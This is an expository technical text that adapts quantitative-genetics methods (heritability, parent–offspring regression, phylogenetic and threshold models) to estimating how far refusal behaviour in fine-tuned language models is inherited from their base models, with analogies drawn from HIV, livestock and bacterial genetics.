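Errors in measuring the base models make the slope too small. If a model refuses 70% of all prompts of a certain kind, its score on a random 100 of them has a sampling variance of 0.7 × 0.3/100 = 0.0021. The true variance among the five base models, in proportions rather than percentage points, is 0.02, so the observed variance would be about 0.0221. The extra variance enters only the slope's denominator, so the slope is multiplied by 0.02/0.0221, a reduction of about 10%. A true slope of 0.5 would appear as 0.45. With 1,000 prompts, the slope would shrink by only about 1%. Noise in the derivatives' scores lowers the correlation but doesn't bias the slope.

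Galton had the same problem, since he often couldn't tell whether people had kept their shoes on. He estimated that half of his height records were off by more than two-thirds of an inch, while half of the population was within 1.7 inches of the mean. By those figures, error made up about 15% of the variance, and correcting for it would raise a slope of two-thirds to nearly 0.8. Rosa gives 0.80 as a typical heritability for human height, though the close match may be partly luck.

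The correction divides the slope by the reliability of the base models' scores, the share of their variance that isn't noise. Testers can estimate reliability by splitting each model's answers into two halves and correlating the results. Chang and colleagues did this with 20 responses to every prompt, splitting them into odd-numbered and even-numbered responses. Their method corrects for randomness in a model's answers, but correcting for chance in the selection of prompts requires splitting the prompts as well.

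Prompts are often less independent than the simple formula assumes. Many jailbreak tests combine a few dozen templates with a few hundred harmful requests, so a model vulnerable to one template fails many prompts at once. In simulations in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026), allowing for such clusters made the standard error of a single model's score 1.4 to 2.1 times as large. Any part of the error that affects all models equally does not change the slope. If the remaining error were 1.5 times as large as the simple formula implies, the shrinkage in the example would be about 19%.

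Testing base models and derivatives on the same prompts creates an opposite error. A base model that happens to do well on the chosen prompts may have derivatives that do well on them for the same reason, and this adds to the covariance. The two errors partly cancel by an unknown amount. Testers can avoid the second error by drawing separate sets of prompts for the two generations, and can then correct for the first.

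### Many derivatives, few parents

Public repositories hold hundreds of derivatives of some base models, which can make a regression look far more precise than it is. Rosa gives an approximate formula for the sampling variance of the slope with N parents and n offspring each:

Var(b) ≈ [n(t − b²) + (1 − t)] / (Nn)

Here t is the correlation among offspring of the same parent. As n grows, the formula approaches (t − b²)/N, so adding offspring cannot reduce it below that value. The formula assumes equal variance in the two generations, as in simple copying, where t and b both equal H².

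With both at 0.5, five base models with 20 derivatives each give a standard error of 0.23. Increasing to 100 derivatives each leaves it at 0.23, but 50 base models with only two derivatives each reduce it to 0.10. An analyst who treated 500 derivatives of five base models as 500 independent points would report a standard error of about 0.04, nearly six times too small. The correct 95% interval for a slope of 0.5 from five base models would run from roughly −0.2 to 1.2. The invented example has a much narrower interval, about 0.36 to 0.64, but only because its points lie almost exactly on a line.

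Even the number of base models can overstate the number of independent data points, since several of them may be versions of one earlier model. Methods that use the whole family tree account for this.

### Matched recipes, inherited luck and ceilings

The slope also misleads when different base models get different recipes. Walsh, Visscher and Lynch (2021), in *Resemblance Between Relatives*, write the covariance between two relatives, x and y, as

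Cov(x, y) = Cov(G_x, G_y) + Cov(G_x, E_y) + Cov(G_y, E_x) + Cov(E_x, E_y)

Only the first term is genetic. Each of the other three contains an environmental effect E, and Walsh and colleagues note that experimenters can often make them zero. In a model lineage, the second term appears when the base model's refusal rate influences the recipe that its derivatives receive.

Developers' choices can change the slope even when the five base models stay the same. If the developers who work with the two most cautious base models also care most about safety, they might add training examples that raise their derivatives' refusal rates by ten points. The averages then become 30, 34, 42, 54 and 60, and the slope rises from 0.5 to 0.8. If developers instead notice the weakness of the two least cautious base models and add the ten points there, the averages become 40, 44, 42, 44 and 50, and the slope drops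 to 0.2. A survey of public models could contain both habits, and Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025), in *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*, warn that comparisons of public models often introduce biases because they aren't controlled experiments.

Chance effects on a parent can also inflate the slope if its offspring inherit them. *Immuno-epidemiological Modeling of HIV-1 Predicts High Heritability of the Set-Point Virus Load* simulates infections in which the patient, who counts as the virus's environment, partly determines which virus is transmitted. In these simulations, the regression overestimates heritability. Many base models have already had some fine-tuning, and the random order of the fine-tuning examples affects the weights that every derivative copies. If an analyst counts this random variation as environmental, the slope will exceed V_G/V_P.

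A ceiling on scores can distort the slope. Suppose a recipe adds 30 points to the refusal rate of each of the five base models. The results would be 80, 90, 100, 110 and 120, but no model can refuse more than 100% of prompts, so the last three all score 100. The slope is 0.5 again, although the recipe has treated every model alike. The problem would show up in a plot, where the points rise steeply and then go flat, or on a scale such as the probit, which stretches differences near 0% and 100%.

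Yang and Park (2026) found a ceiling of this kind in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*. They trained 278 small networks on statements about the positions of 5,175 cities, changing only the random seed, and then fine-tuned each to compute a new kind of angle between cities. On new questions of the type used in fine-tuning, median accuracy was 0.89, and networks with very different abilities scored about equally well. On harder questions that combined cities from the Americas with cities elsewhere, accuracy ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Testing only on the easier questions would have missed most of the variation.

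### Comparing families instead of parents and offspring

Regression needs a meaningful score for every base model, and sometimes there isn't one. A model fresh from pretraining may simply continue a harmful prompt with more text instead of answering or refusing it. The alternative is to ignore the parents' scores and ask whether derivatives of the same base model resemble one another more than they resemble other derivatives. The measure is the intraclass correlation:

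t = variance between families / total variance

The variance between families equals the covariance between members of the same family, so t is also the correlation between two derivatives of one base model. If copying is faithful and family members share no other influences, t estimates H².

In an analysis of variance, the mean square within families estimates the within-family variance. The mean square between families estimates that variance plus n times the between-family variance, where n is the number of offspring in each family. In Rosa's example of ten families of five, the mean squares are 45 between families and 20 within them, so the between-family variance is (45 − 20)/5 = 5 and the intraclass correlation t is 5/(5 + 20) = 0.2. For full siblings, this puts an upper limit of 0.4 on h². If the families were ten base models with five derivatives each, the same mean squares would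 give an H² of 0.2, with a standard error of about 0.14.

The intraclass correlation, t, can differ widely from the slope. Suppose each derivative average in the refusal example comes from ten models. Then t is about 0.71 if the refusal rates within each family have a standard deviation of 5 points, and about 0.16 if the standard deviation is 15 points. The slope is 0.5 in both cases because it depends only on the family averages.

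Yang and Park's networks show the opposite disagreement, in which families differ clearly but the parent's score predicts little. They fine-tuned seven of the pretrained networks 14 times each, and apart from borderline cases, results varied much less within families than between them. Yet across all 278 networks, the final pretraining error explained only 17% of the variance in accuracy on the harder questions. The useful inherited trait was the network's internal representation of the cities. When Yang and Park trained two poor networks to imitate the internal representation of a very good one, their accuracy after fine-tuning rose to 0.28 and 0.27, while imitating its outputs did not help. A regression on pretraining error would have suggested weak inheritance only because it used the wrong parental trait. These were tiny networks in an artificial world, so the size of the gap may not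 carry over to ordinary language models.

The two methods should agree when the copying is faithful and both generations vary equally. A mixed model estimates the same ratio of variances as the intraclass correlation, and in Bachmann and colleagues' simulations of HIV it gave nearly the same heritabilities as the slope. The mixed model can handle families of any size and adjust for other influences, such as a patient's age or an AI model's size. But it can't separate inheritance from other things a family shares, so if all the derivatives of one base model come from the same developer, the effects of the developer's habits count as inheritance.

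### A crossed common-recipe experiment

The best protection against matched recipes is to assign them by design. An experimenter takes several base models, applies each of several recipes to every one of them, and repeats each combination with several random seeds. The score of a derivative is then

y = overall mean + base model + recipe + (base model × recipe) + seed

The fourth term is the interaction, which is present when a recipe affects some base models more than others. Plant breeders use nearly the same equation when they grow every variety in several places, with several plots in each. Varieties correspond to base models, places to recipes, and plots to random seeds.

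Giving every base model the same set of recipes removes the link between a base model and its treatment. The set needs several recipes because, with only one, the interaction between base model and recipe can't be distinguished from a difference between base models. Chang and colleagues' main experiment has this limitation because it uses a single recipe. Repeated seeds are also needed to distinguish the interaction from chance.

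Variation due to chance can be large. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) trained five copies of each combination of base model and dataset. In the most extreme case, a small Llama model's harmfulness score could be 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the seed. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) varied only the seed and found that training runs differed by roughly twice as much as the usual error bar for a benchmark score would suggest.

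A crossed experiment yields more than one heritability, so the experimenter has to choose which to report. Suppose the variance is 60 for base models, 100 for recipes, 20 for the interaction and 20 for seeds. Among all derivatives, the base model accounts for 60/200, or 30%. Among derivatives made with one particular recipe, the recipe variance disappears and the interaction adds to the variance between base models, so the figure is 80/100, or 80%. If the experimenter averages each base model's results over four recipes and three seeds per recipe, the figure is 60/(60 + 20/4 + 20/12), or 90%. Rosa points out that plant breeders report inconsistent values of H² because the value depends on how many environments, plots and plants they average over.

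Some existing experiments have part of this structure. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) crossed two base models with two instruction datasets and three seeds to find the origin of 32 cognitive biases, such as a preference for options described in terms of survival rather than death. The design is complete, but two base models allow only one comparison between parents, which is not enough to estimate a variance. Harada and colleagues crossed ten base models with ten datasets and found clear interactions. The same two datasets could complement each other in one model and conflict in another.

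*Post-Training Recipe, More Than Model Family, Shapes Multi-Agent LLM Conversational Behavior* (2026) counts the training algorithm, the data, the trainer's choices in curating the data and the output format as parts of one recipe. This grouping is enough for estimating heritability, but finding out which part erased a trait requires varying the parts separately.

Twenty base models, four recipes and three seeds would require 240 fine-tuning runs. An experiment of this size is feasible, since Harada and colleagues trained 1,070 models, most with around 7 billion parameters. If the budget is smaller, according to Rosa's formula, it is better to cut seeds before base models, as long as at least two seeds remain. The experimenter could fit a separate slope for each recipe to see which recipes preserve the differences among base models.

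## Estimating heritability from whole family trees

Parent–offspring regression ignores siblings and cousins, and the intraclass correlation ignores everyone else. Livestock records cover all these relatives, in families of very uneven size. Breeders use them together in a mixed model known as the animal model, which gives every animal its own genetic value:

y = fixed effects + a + e

The fixed effects are known influences such as age or sex, a is the sum of the animal's additive genetic effects, and e is everything else. Nobody can observe a directly. The model instead assumes how closely the values of any two animals, i and j, should vary together:

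Cov(a_i, a_j) = A_ij × V_A

A_ij is the relatedness of the two animals. It is ½ for a parent and its offspring or for full siblings, ¼ for half-siblings and ⅛ for first cousins. If V_A is 40, the trait covariance should be 10 between half-siblings and 5 between first cousins.

The software tries different values of V_A and V_E and keeps the ones that make the recorded traits most probable. Breeders usually use a version called restricted maximum likelihood (REML), which accounts for the averages being estimated from the same data. In the earlier example of four plants, the variance of 50 is the ordinary maximum likelihood estimate, which is the sum of the squared deviations, 200, divided by four. This estimate is too low on average for a larger population, because a sample lies closer to its own mean than to the true one. REML divides by three instead, which gives about 67. The correction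 matters most when the model has many fixed effects.

### Descent without sex

A relatedness of ½ or ¼ makes sense only if each parent passes on half its genes. In 1991 the geneticist Michael Lynch adapted the animal model to species, which have no such fractions, by measuring relatedness as shared history. In the simplest version, the trait takes small random steps up or down along every branch of the tree, a process called Brownian motion. Two lineages share every step before they split and none afterward, so their covariance depends on the path they share from the root:

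Cov(i, j) = σ² × t_ij

Var(i) = σ² × t_i + σ_e²

Here t_ij is the length of the shared path, t_i is the whole distance from the root to i, σ² is the variance that each unit of path adds, and σ_e² is the variance that doesn't follow the tree. If all the tips are at distance t from the root, the phylogenetic heritability is

H² = σ²t / (σ²t + σ_e²)

This is a broad-sense figure when the organism copies its whole genotype.

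Suppose a developer trains model M further into two releases, X and Y. Other developers then fine-tune X into A and B, and Y into C and D. In thousands of training steps, X is 3 from M, and A and B are each 1 from X. Y is 2 from M, and C and D are each 2 from Y. All four derivatives are therefore 4 from M. If each thousand steps adds 20 to the variance of the refusal rate (in squared percentage points) and σ_e² is also 20, the covariance matrix is:

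| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 60 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 100 | 40 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 40 | 100 |

The heritability is 80/100, or 0.8. An analyst who knew only the covariances could calculate this. A and B share 3 units of path and have a covariance of 60, so each unit adds 20, and four units account for 80 of the total variance of 100. A covariance can't be estimated from a single pair, so in practice the method pools evidence from every pair in a large tree.

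Parent–offspring regression is a special case. X has a variance of 3 × 20 + 20 = 80 and a covariance of 60 with A, so regressing A on X would give a slope of 60/80 = 0.75, which is the heritability among models at X's distance from the root.

Biologists often report Pagel's λ instead, a number that scales down the covariances between tips without changing their variances. At λ = 1 the trait follows the tree exactly as Brownian motion predicts, and at λ = 0 related tips are no more alike than unrelated tips. When all the tips are equally far from the root, λ equals the phylogenetic heritability, so it is 0.8 in the example.

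Small trees give very poor estimates of λ. Boettiger, Coop and Ralph (2011), in *Is your phylogeny informative?*, simulated 1,000 datasets with a true λ of 0.6 on a tree of 13 finch species. The most common estimate was 0 and the next most common was 1. On a tree with 281 tips, 95% of the estimates fell between 0.45 and 0.69.

### Why estimates for HIV disagreed

HIV is the closest biological precedent for a model lineage. Researchers have tried for years to estimate how much of the variation in viral load (the amount of virus in a patient's blood) is due to the virus's genes.

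Regressions of recipients on donors gave moderate estimates of heritability. Blanquart, Wymant and colleagues (2017), in *Viral genetic variation accounts for a third of variability*, cite a combined estimate of 33% from 433 African couples. Estimates from trees varied far more. *Phylogenetic Approach Reveals That Virus Genotype Largely Determines HIV Set-Point Viral Load* supported a high heritability, which *A Strong Case for Viral Genetic Factors in HIV Virulence* lists as 59%. *The Contribution of Viral Genotype to Plasma Viral Set-Point in HIV Infection* reported only 5.7% for patients in the United Kingdom. Mitov and Stadler got 21% when they reanalyzed the British data with a different model of evolution.

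| Data | Method | Heritability (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 433 African couples | Donor–recipient regression | 33% (20–46%) |
| 134 Swiss men | Tree, Brownian motion | 59% (45–73%) |
| 8,483 British patients | Tree, Brownian motion | 5.7% (2.8–8.6%) |
| The same British patients | Tree, Ornstein–Uhlenbeck | 21% (14–29%) |
| 1,581 European patients | Tree, Brownian motion | 17% (8–26%) |
| The same European patients | Tree, Ornstein–Uhlenbeck | 31% (15–43%) |

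The Ornstein–Uhlenbeck model is Brownian motion with a pull toward a typical value. Under Brownian motion alone, the variance among lineages grows without limit. The European patients' viral loads varied about as much near the root of the tree as far from it. A Brownian model can fit that pattern only with a small σ², which makes the heritability low. The pull lets the variance level off, so a high heritability can fit the same data.

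The pull also makes relatives grow less alike. In the British data, Mitov and Stadler estimated the correlation between two patients whose viruses are a distance d apart as roughly

0.21 × e^(−28.78d)

where d is in mutations per position in the genome. The resemblance halves with every 0.02 of distance. The Brownian model gave a nearly flat line that started at only 0.08 and missed the strong resemblance among close relatives. As a check that did not depend on either model, Mitov and Stadler compared 116 pairs of patients whose viruses were almost identical, and got correlations of 0.17 and 0.22 by two methods.

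Mitov and Stadler simulated epidemics with known heritability to measure how much evolution inside patients lowers each kind of estimate. Without natural selection, donor–recipient regression was too low by 0.25 on average and the Brownian tree model by 0.17, while the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck tree model was within about 0.01. The Ornstein–Uhlenbeck model can work without selection because random mutation among a limited number of gene variants also erases resemblance at a steady rate. A good fit therefore does not prove selection, even though biologists usually interpret the model's pull as selection for an optimum.

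The data alone still don't settle which model to use. For the 1,581 Europeans, all with the same subtype of the virus, the two models fitted almost equally well, and Blanquart and colleagues favored the higher figure partly on biological grounds. Recent work has converged on about 20% to 30%, according to *Evidence for circulation of high-virulence HIV-1 subtype B variants*.

Model lineages are likely to have the same problem. Over a branch of length d, the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck model multiplies each lineage's deviation from the typical value by e^(−αd), where α is the strength of the pull toward that value. A recipe that keeps only a share k of the differences among base models acts like this pull, whereas Brownian motion assumes that k is 1. If most recipes move refusal rates toward a common level, a Brownian tree will underestimate heritability among language models, as it did among viruses.

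For AI models, the rate at which resemblance fades along the family tree is more informative than the correlation between identical copies, because it shows how many rounds of fine-tuning a trait persists through. The correlation between identical copies would be close to 1 for any trait measured with a precise test. The equivalent correlation for HIV, between patients with identical viruses, is worth reporting because differences between the patients keep it well below 1.

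### What bacteria add

Studies of bacteria often estimate heritability from the genome instead of a family tree. *Inferring the heritability of bacterial traits in the era of machine learning* (Mai, Lees and colleagues, 2022) describes this as regressing the trait on many thousands of genetic variants at once. The share of trait variance that the variants jointly explain is the narrow-sense heritability, h².

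Bacterial studies can estimate additive effects for two reasons, even though one-parent descent alone can't separate them from other inherited effects. Many bacteria occasionally exchange DNA, which puts the same variant into different genomes. The regression also assumes that effects are additive, as *Genome-wide association studies of global Mycobacterium tuberculosis resistance to 13 antimicrobials* states in its definition of heritability. Where bacteria exchange little DNA, long stretches of the genome are inherited together, and the method can't tell a variant that causes resistance from one that merely marks the lineage.

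The results also depend heavily on the method. Mai and colleagues compared six machine-learning approaches with a standard genetic program, using simulated traits and real data on antibiotic resistance in several species. They found that performance varied widely. For language models, the nearest equivalent would be a regression on task vectors within a single family.

### Recovering a tree from behavior

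All these methods need a tree, and many developers don't say which model they started from. *PhyloLM* fills the gap by sampling short continuations of the same text from each model. It uses 128 openings, taken from mathematical solutions or computer code, and draws 32 continuations of each. For models with different tokenizers, it compares only the first four characters. The similarity of two models is

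S = ΣP₁P₂ / √(ΣP₁² × ΣP₂²)

where P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities that the two models give to each continuation, and the sums run over all continuations of all openings. Suppose there is one opening with two possible continuations. If one model chooses them 80% and 20% of the time and the other chooses each half the time, S is 0.86. The distance is −log S, or 0.15. A standard algorithm called neighbor joining then turns the distances into a tree.

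*PhyloLM* recovered the correct branching for five Mistral derivatives with a documented history. When it used text openings from code instead of mathematics, it still got the branching right but misplaced the root. In a larger tree, the OPT and Pythia families and one Falcon model appeared close together, although none descends from another. All of them were trained on versions of Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages, so shared training data can make unrelated models look related. The algorithm also puts every model at the tip of a branch, even a model such as Mistral 7B, which is the parent of others in the tree.

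*LLM DNA* gives each model 600 prompts, converts its whole answers into vectors that represent their meaning, and compresses the result to 128 numbers. The study tested whether these numbers could distinguish 83 pairs of models documented as related on Hugging Face from 83 random pairs. The best version had an area under the curve of 0.992, so a related pair almost always scored higher than a random one. Its accuracy was 93%, compared with 74% for *PhyloLM*.

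The method would be less reliable for building a tree than these figures suggest. Each test used only about 33 pairs, half of them related, and the reported precision and recall imply that the method wrongly flagged about one unrelated pair in ten. The 305 models in the study form 46,360 pairs, so at that rate the method would flag more than 4,000 pairs beyond the 83 documented as related. Some of these would be real relatives with missing records. The study's list of supposed errors includes several pairs of Qwen models that are probably related, but it also includes a Falcon model paired with a Qwen model. Accuracy fell to 87% among models with the same tokenizer, which are harder to tell apart.

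A heritability estimate also needs the direction of descent and the length of each branch, and the test provides neither. Behavioral distance is a poor measure of branch length. When the researchers fine-tuned a Llama model on 10 mathematics examples, its distance from the original was 0.69, and with 10,000 examples it was only 0.80. Brownian motion assumes that variance grows in proportion to branch length. If branch lengths were based on the amount of training, most of an early jump like this would be counted in σ_e², as if it were not heritable, even though the change is in the weights and the next derivative would inherit it.

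### The circularity of behavior-based trees

A tree built from behavior can't independently test whether behavior is inherited. Suppose twenty unrelated base models each receive either a cautious recipe or a permissive one. Derivatives with the same recipe answer many prompts alike, so the algorithm places them on the same branch. Refusal rates then follow the tree closely and λ is estimated near 1, even if the base models had no effect on refusal.

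*LLM DNA* counts a change to a model as evolution only if it shifts behavior by less than a set amount, and then proves that evolved models have similar "DNA". A fine-tuned model that behaved very differently from its parent would fall outside this definition. Inheritance is therefore part of the definition, and the proof does not show how often traits survive fine-tuning.

The distances in *PhyloLM* reveal much besides descent. They predicted about half of the variance in benchmark scores, even though the predictor for each family was trained only on other families. This is useful for estimating a new model's scores, but someone who treated the distances as a measure of kinship could easily mistake the result for strong heritability.

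A researcher could build the tree without any prompts about safety, since *LLM DNA* worked about as well on strings of random words as on benchmark questions. This helps only partly, because a training recipe that changes refusal may also change a model's general style, which would affect the tree.

HIV researchers avoid most of this problem by building the tree from gene sequences and measuring viral load separately. Blanquart and colleagues also removed positions in the genome where drugs or the immune system favor the same mutations in unrelated patients, though this made little difference to their results. For AI models, the closest equivalents to gene sequences are developers' records and the weights. Shang, Li and colleagues (2026) combine weights with behavior in *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*. They build an extra model from the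 difference between the suspected parent's weights and the child's, then check whether the responses of the child and the extra model together account for the parent's responses. Models that merely share a training recipe should be less likely to show this relationship, but the check requires both models' weights and the parent's starting weights, which closed developers rarely release.

### Missing links, merges and uneven sampling

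A missing ancestor usually makes heritability look too low. If the records omit X and list A and B as separate derivatives of M, the tree predicts a covariance of 0 between A and B instead of 60. Across many such cases, the fitted model would assign the unexplained resemblance to σ_e². The analyst doesn't need a score for X but does need to know that A and B both descend from it. False links have a similar effect because the tree then predicts resemblance between unrelated models.

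Merges don't fit on a tree, because they have two or more parents. If a developer merges A and C equally and the trait is additive, the merged model should have a covariance of 30 with B, half of A's, and 20 with D, half of C's. A tree that listed only A as the parent would predict 60 and 0. The animal model can handle merges because it needs only a matrix of relatedness, not a tree. HIV strains can also combine within one patient, producing a recombinant. Many of the less common subtypes in the European data were recombinants, and Blanquart and colleagues warn that a single tree cannot represent their history properly.

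The choice of models also affects the heritability estimate. In the same study, heritability was not significant among 742 Swiss patients, possibly because their viruses were too similar. A sample made up mostly of derivatives of one popular base model would have the same weakness, however large it was. Sample size matters too, since Blanquart and colleagues needed at least 500 patients for a reliable estimate.

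Published models are not a random sample either. Developers tend to release the derivatives that turned out well, which narrows the range of scores. Developers' habits also differ, and related models tend to share them, just as some influences on viral load clustered on the HIV tree. Without adjustment for patients' sex, age and similar factors, the European estimate would have been 35% instead of 31%. Adjusting for country lowered it by five or six points, but part of that drop was real heritability, because the virus differs between countries. Adjusting for the developer of each language model would raise the same problem, since it would also remove many real differences among base models.

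## Treating refusal as a threshold trait

Refusing a given prompt is a yes-or-no outcome, like having a disease, but the methods described so far treat a refusal rate as if it varied smoothly, like height or viral load. Geneticists handle yes-or-no traits by assuming that a continuous quantity underlies the outcome.

### Liability and the threshold

Sewall Wright introduced the idea of a threshold trait in 1934 to explain why some guinea pigs have four toes and others three. As Fraser (1976) recounts in *The Multifactorial/Threshold Concept*, Wright's first crosses between a four-toed strain and a normal one gave the proportions that a single recessive gene would produce. When he bred from the offspring, the results no longer fit that explanation. Wright concluded that several factors add up to an underlying tendency, and that the extra toe appears only when this tendency passes a threshold.

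*The inheritance of liability to certain diseases* (Falconer, 1965) applied the idea to human disease. Falconer called the underlying quantity liability and included in it both a person's innate tendencies and their circumstances, such as exposure to an infection. In his model, everyone whose liability exceeds a fixed threshold has the disease. Nobody can measure liability directly, so he defined its scale as the one on which it follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, with the standard deviation as the unit.

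This lets us estimate heritability from two frequencies. In Falconer's example, 6 of 1,473 relatives of healthy people had kidney stones (0.4%), compared with 36 of 1,437 relatives of patients (2.5%). In a normal distribution, the top 0.4% begins 2.65 standard deviations above the mean and the top 2.5% begins 1.96 above it. The patients' relatives were therefore 0.69 standard deviations closer to the threshold on average. The patients must average 2.96 standard deviations above the population mean, since only people above the threshold have kidney stones. Their relatives shared 0.69/2.96 of this deviation, or 0.23. These were parents, siblings and children, who share half their genes with the patient, so the heritability of liability is twice as large, or 46%.

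The threshold model also explains why relatives of affected people can be at greater risk when the affected person belongs to the sex that gets the condition less often. Pyloric stenosis, a blockage of the stomach outlet in infants, affects about five in a thousand boys and one in a thousand girls. If girls are normally further from the threshold, an affected girl must have an unusually high liability, and her relatives should be at greater risk than an affected boy's. In Falconer's data, 17% of the brothers and sons of affected females had the condition, compared with 5% of the brothers and sons of affected males.

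The same prediction could be tested in AI models. If a strict recipe rarely produces unsafe derivatives, a base model that yields one under that recipe is probably unusually prone to unsafe behavior. Its other derivatives should then be unsafe more often than those of a base model that yielded an unsafe derivative under a lax recipe.

### Converting between the two scales

Dempster and Lerner published a conversion between the heritability of liability and the heritability of the yes-or-no outcome in 1950. Let K be the frequency of the outcome and z the height of the normal curve at the threshold. If everyone's liability rose by a small amount d, the frequency would rise by about z × d. A genetic effect on liability therefore changes the chance of the outcome by about z times as much, which makes the genetic variance of the outcome about z²h². The total variance of a yes-or-no outcome is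 K(1 − K). Dividing one by the other and rearranging gives

h²(liability) = h²(observed) × K(1 − K)/z²

The same heritability of liability looks much smaller when the outcome is rare:

| Frequency of the outcome (K) | z | K(1 − K)/z² | Observed heritability if liability's is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.399 | 1.57 | 0.32 |
| 20% | 0.280 | 2.04 | 0.24 |
| 5% | 0.103 | 4.47 | 0.11 |
| 1% | 0.027 | 13.9 | 0.04 |

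If refusals make up half of the responses in one survey and 5% in another, an analyst who compares heritability estimates on the observed scale could conclude that refusal is three times as heritable in the first, even if liability is equally heritable in both.

The sampling of models matters too. A researcher who wants enough unsafe models to study might collect equal numbers of safe and unsafe ones, although only 5% of all models are unsafe. The observed heritability would then be about 0.59 instead of 0.11. Wray and Visscher, in *Quantitative genetics of binary disease traits*, give a corrected formula for medical studies that oversample patients, where P is the share of patients in the sample:

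h²(liability) = h²(observed) × K²(1 − K)² / [z²P(1 − P)]

### Whole models and single responses

Developers and regulators may class a whole model as safe or unsafe, for example by whether it refuses at least 95% of a set of harmful prompts. Suppose 5% of derivatives are unsafe and the liability to be unsafe has an H² of 0.5. If derivatives of the same base model are treated as identical twins, each sibling of an unsafe model has about a 24% chance of being unsafe. Most siblings would therefore pass the test, which could easily look like weak inheritance.

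Falconer's method gives an H² of 0.46 from these two frequencies. This estimate is slightly low because the method doesn't account for relatives of affected individuals varying less than the general population. A 1972 refinement by Reich, James and Morris corrects for this and gives 0.50.

Dempster and Lerner's conversion does much worse here. The correlation between siblings on the yes-or-no scale is 0.20, and multiplying it by 4.47 gives 0.91. Wray and Visscher explain that effects that add up on the liability scale can interact strongly on the yes-or-no scale, and that close relatives share more of these interactions. Derivatives of one base model share all of them. The conversion suits livestock records with many half-siblings, but for model families, estimating the liability directly is better.

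A threshold can also apply to each response. The model refuses when its liability to refuse a particular prompt, plus some luck in its choice of words, exceeds the threshold. Statisticians fit this with a mixed model:

Φ⁻¹(probability of refusal) = mean + base model + recipe + derivative + prompt + (base model × prompt)

Φ⁻¹ is the probit, which turns a probability into a position on the normal curve. The derivative term covers differences among models with the same base and recipe, such as those due to the random seed. The last term allows some base models to be especially sensitive to certain prompts. Luck has a variance of 1 by convention. A logit version uses the similar logistic curve instead, which gives luck a variance of about 3.29.

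As in a crossed experiment, heritability depends on what the analyst averages over. Suppose every derivative gets the same recipe, the interaction is negligible, and the variance is 0.6 for base models, 0.2 for derivatives of the same base, 1.2 for prompts and 1.0 for luck. The total is 3.0, so the base model accounts for 20% of the variation in single responses. Across a long, fixed set of prompts, luck averages out, and the prompts add no variation between models because every model gets the same ones. The base model then accounts for 0.6/0.8, or 75%, of the variation in models' overall liability to refuse.

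*Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues, 2026) fitted a logit model of this kind to mathematics problems in 15 languages, with separate terms for model family, model, language, problem and the combination of model and language. A study of refusal could replace languages with types of harm, though the family term would still mix the effects of pretraining with those of the developer's usual recipe.

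### Ceilings that look like inheritance

Equal changes in liability can produce very different changes in refusal rates. The table shows how refusal rates would change if a recipe lowered liability by one standard deviation, measured across one model's responses.

| Refusal rate before | Refusal rate after | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 98.2% | 1.7 |
| 99% | 91% | 8 |
| 80% | 44% | 36 |
| 50% | 16% | 34 |

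The recipe weakened both models' underlying tendency to refuse by the same amount, but the derivative of the 99% refuser seems to have inherited most of its parent's caution, while the derivative of the 80% refuser seems to have lost nearly half. If every base model in a survey refused 99.9% of prompts, the derivatives would all refuse about 98% and look like faithful copies of their parents.

This affects the evidence that safety behavior is stable within model families. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* reports that Llama models from three generations gave unsafe answers to fewer than 0.12% of toxic prompts on one benchmark, with close to zero variance within the family. But a rate that low leaves little room for variance. A fall from 0.12% to 0.02% would be a shift of half a unit of liability, and the same shift would lower a 50% rate to 31%.

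Harder prompts can bring refusal rates down from near 100%. In *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026), a fine-tuned Llama model complied with 2% of the plainly harmful requests in each of two test sets, but with an average of 21% across four tougher benchmarks, most of them built around jailbreaks. Jailbreaks may also test somewhat different abilities, so the two kinds of prompt are not fully interchangeable.

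Converting percentages to liability afterward is less reliable. A model that refuses every prompt would have an infinite liability, so analysts commonly add half a refusal to the count and one prompt to the total. A perfect score then gives a liability of 2.58 with 100 prompts and 3.29 with 1,000, so the result depends partly on the number of prompts. Sampling error also grows as the refusal rate approaches 100%. With 100 independent prompts, the standard error of the liability is about 0.14 for a model that refuses 80% of them and 0.37 for one that refuses 99%.

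The one-unit fall is also an assumption. A tester could check it by sorting prompts by difficulty and converting each group's refusal rate to a probit. If the recipe lowers liability evenly, every group's probit should fall by the same amount.

### What the threshold model assumes

Fraser points out that without a way to measure liability, we can't test whether it is normally distributed or whether the effects on it are additive. Disease data usually cover only the extreme tail of the distribution, so they reveal little about the rest. A single gene with a large effect, combined with many smaller influences, can fit the same data. Falconer warned that his method fails in that case, and that the only sign might be an implausibly high heritability estimate.

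Language models have an equivalent of such a gene, because some developers deliberately strip refusal from a model and publish the result. In a sample that included both these models and ordinary derivatives, liability would probably form two clusters instead of one bell curve. It would be better to analyze the altered models separately.

Refusal is easier to study than disease in one respect. Testers can ask a model the same question a thousand times and estimate its probability of refusing, which shows how close the model is to the threshold. Medical researchers can't rerun a patient's life to estimate the probability of disease in the same way.

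Falconer's comparison also requires liability to have the same variance in both groups, and fine-tuning could easily make the variances differ. Suppose a population of models has a mean liability 2 units on the safe side of the threshold and a standard deviation of 1, so that 2.3% are unsafe. If fine-tuning left the mean alone but raised the standard deviation to 1.5, 9.1% would be unsafe. An analyst who assumed equal variances would wrongly conclude that the mean had moved 0.67 units closer to the threshold.

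A single threshold may also be too simple for the range of answers models give. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) sorted 2.4 million responses into six types, including requests for clarification and safe partial help. About a third were requests for clarification, roughly twice the number of refusals. Counting clarification requests as non-refusals puts them in the same category as full compliance.

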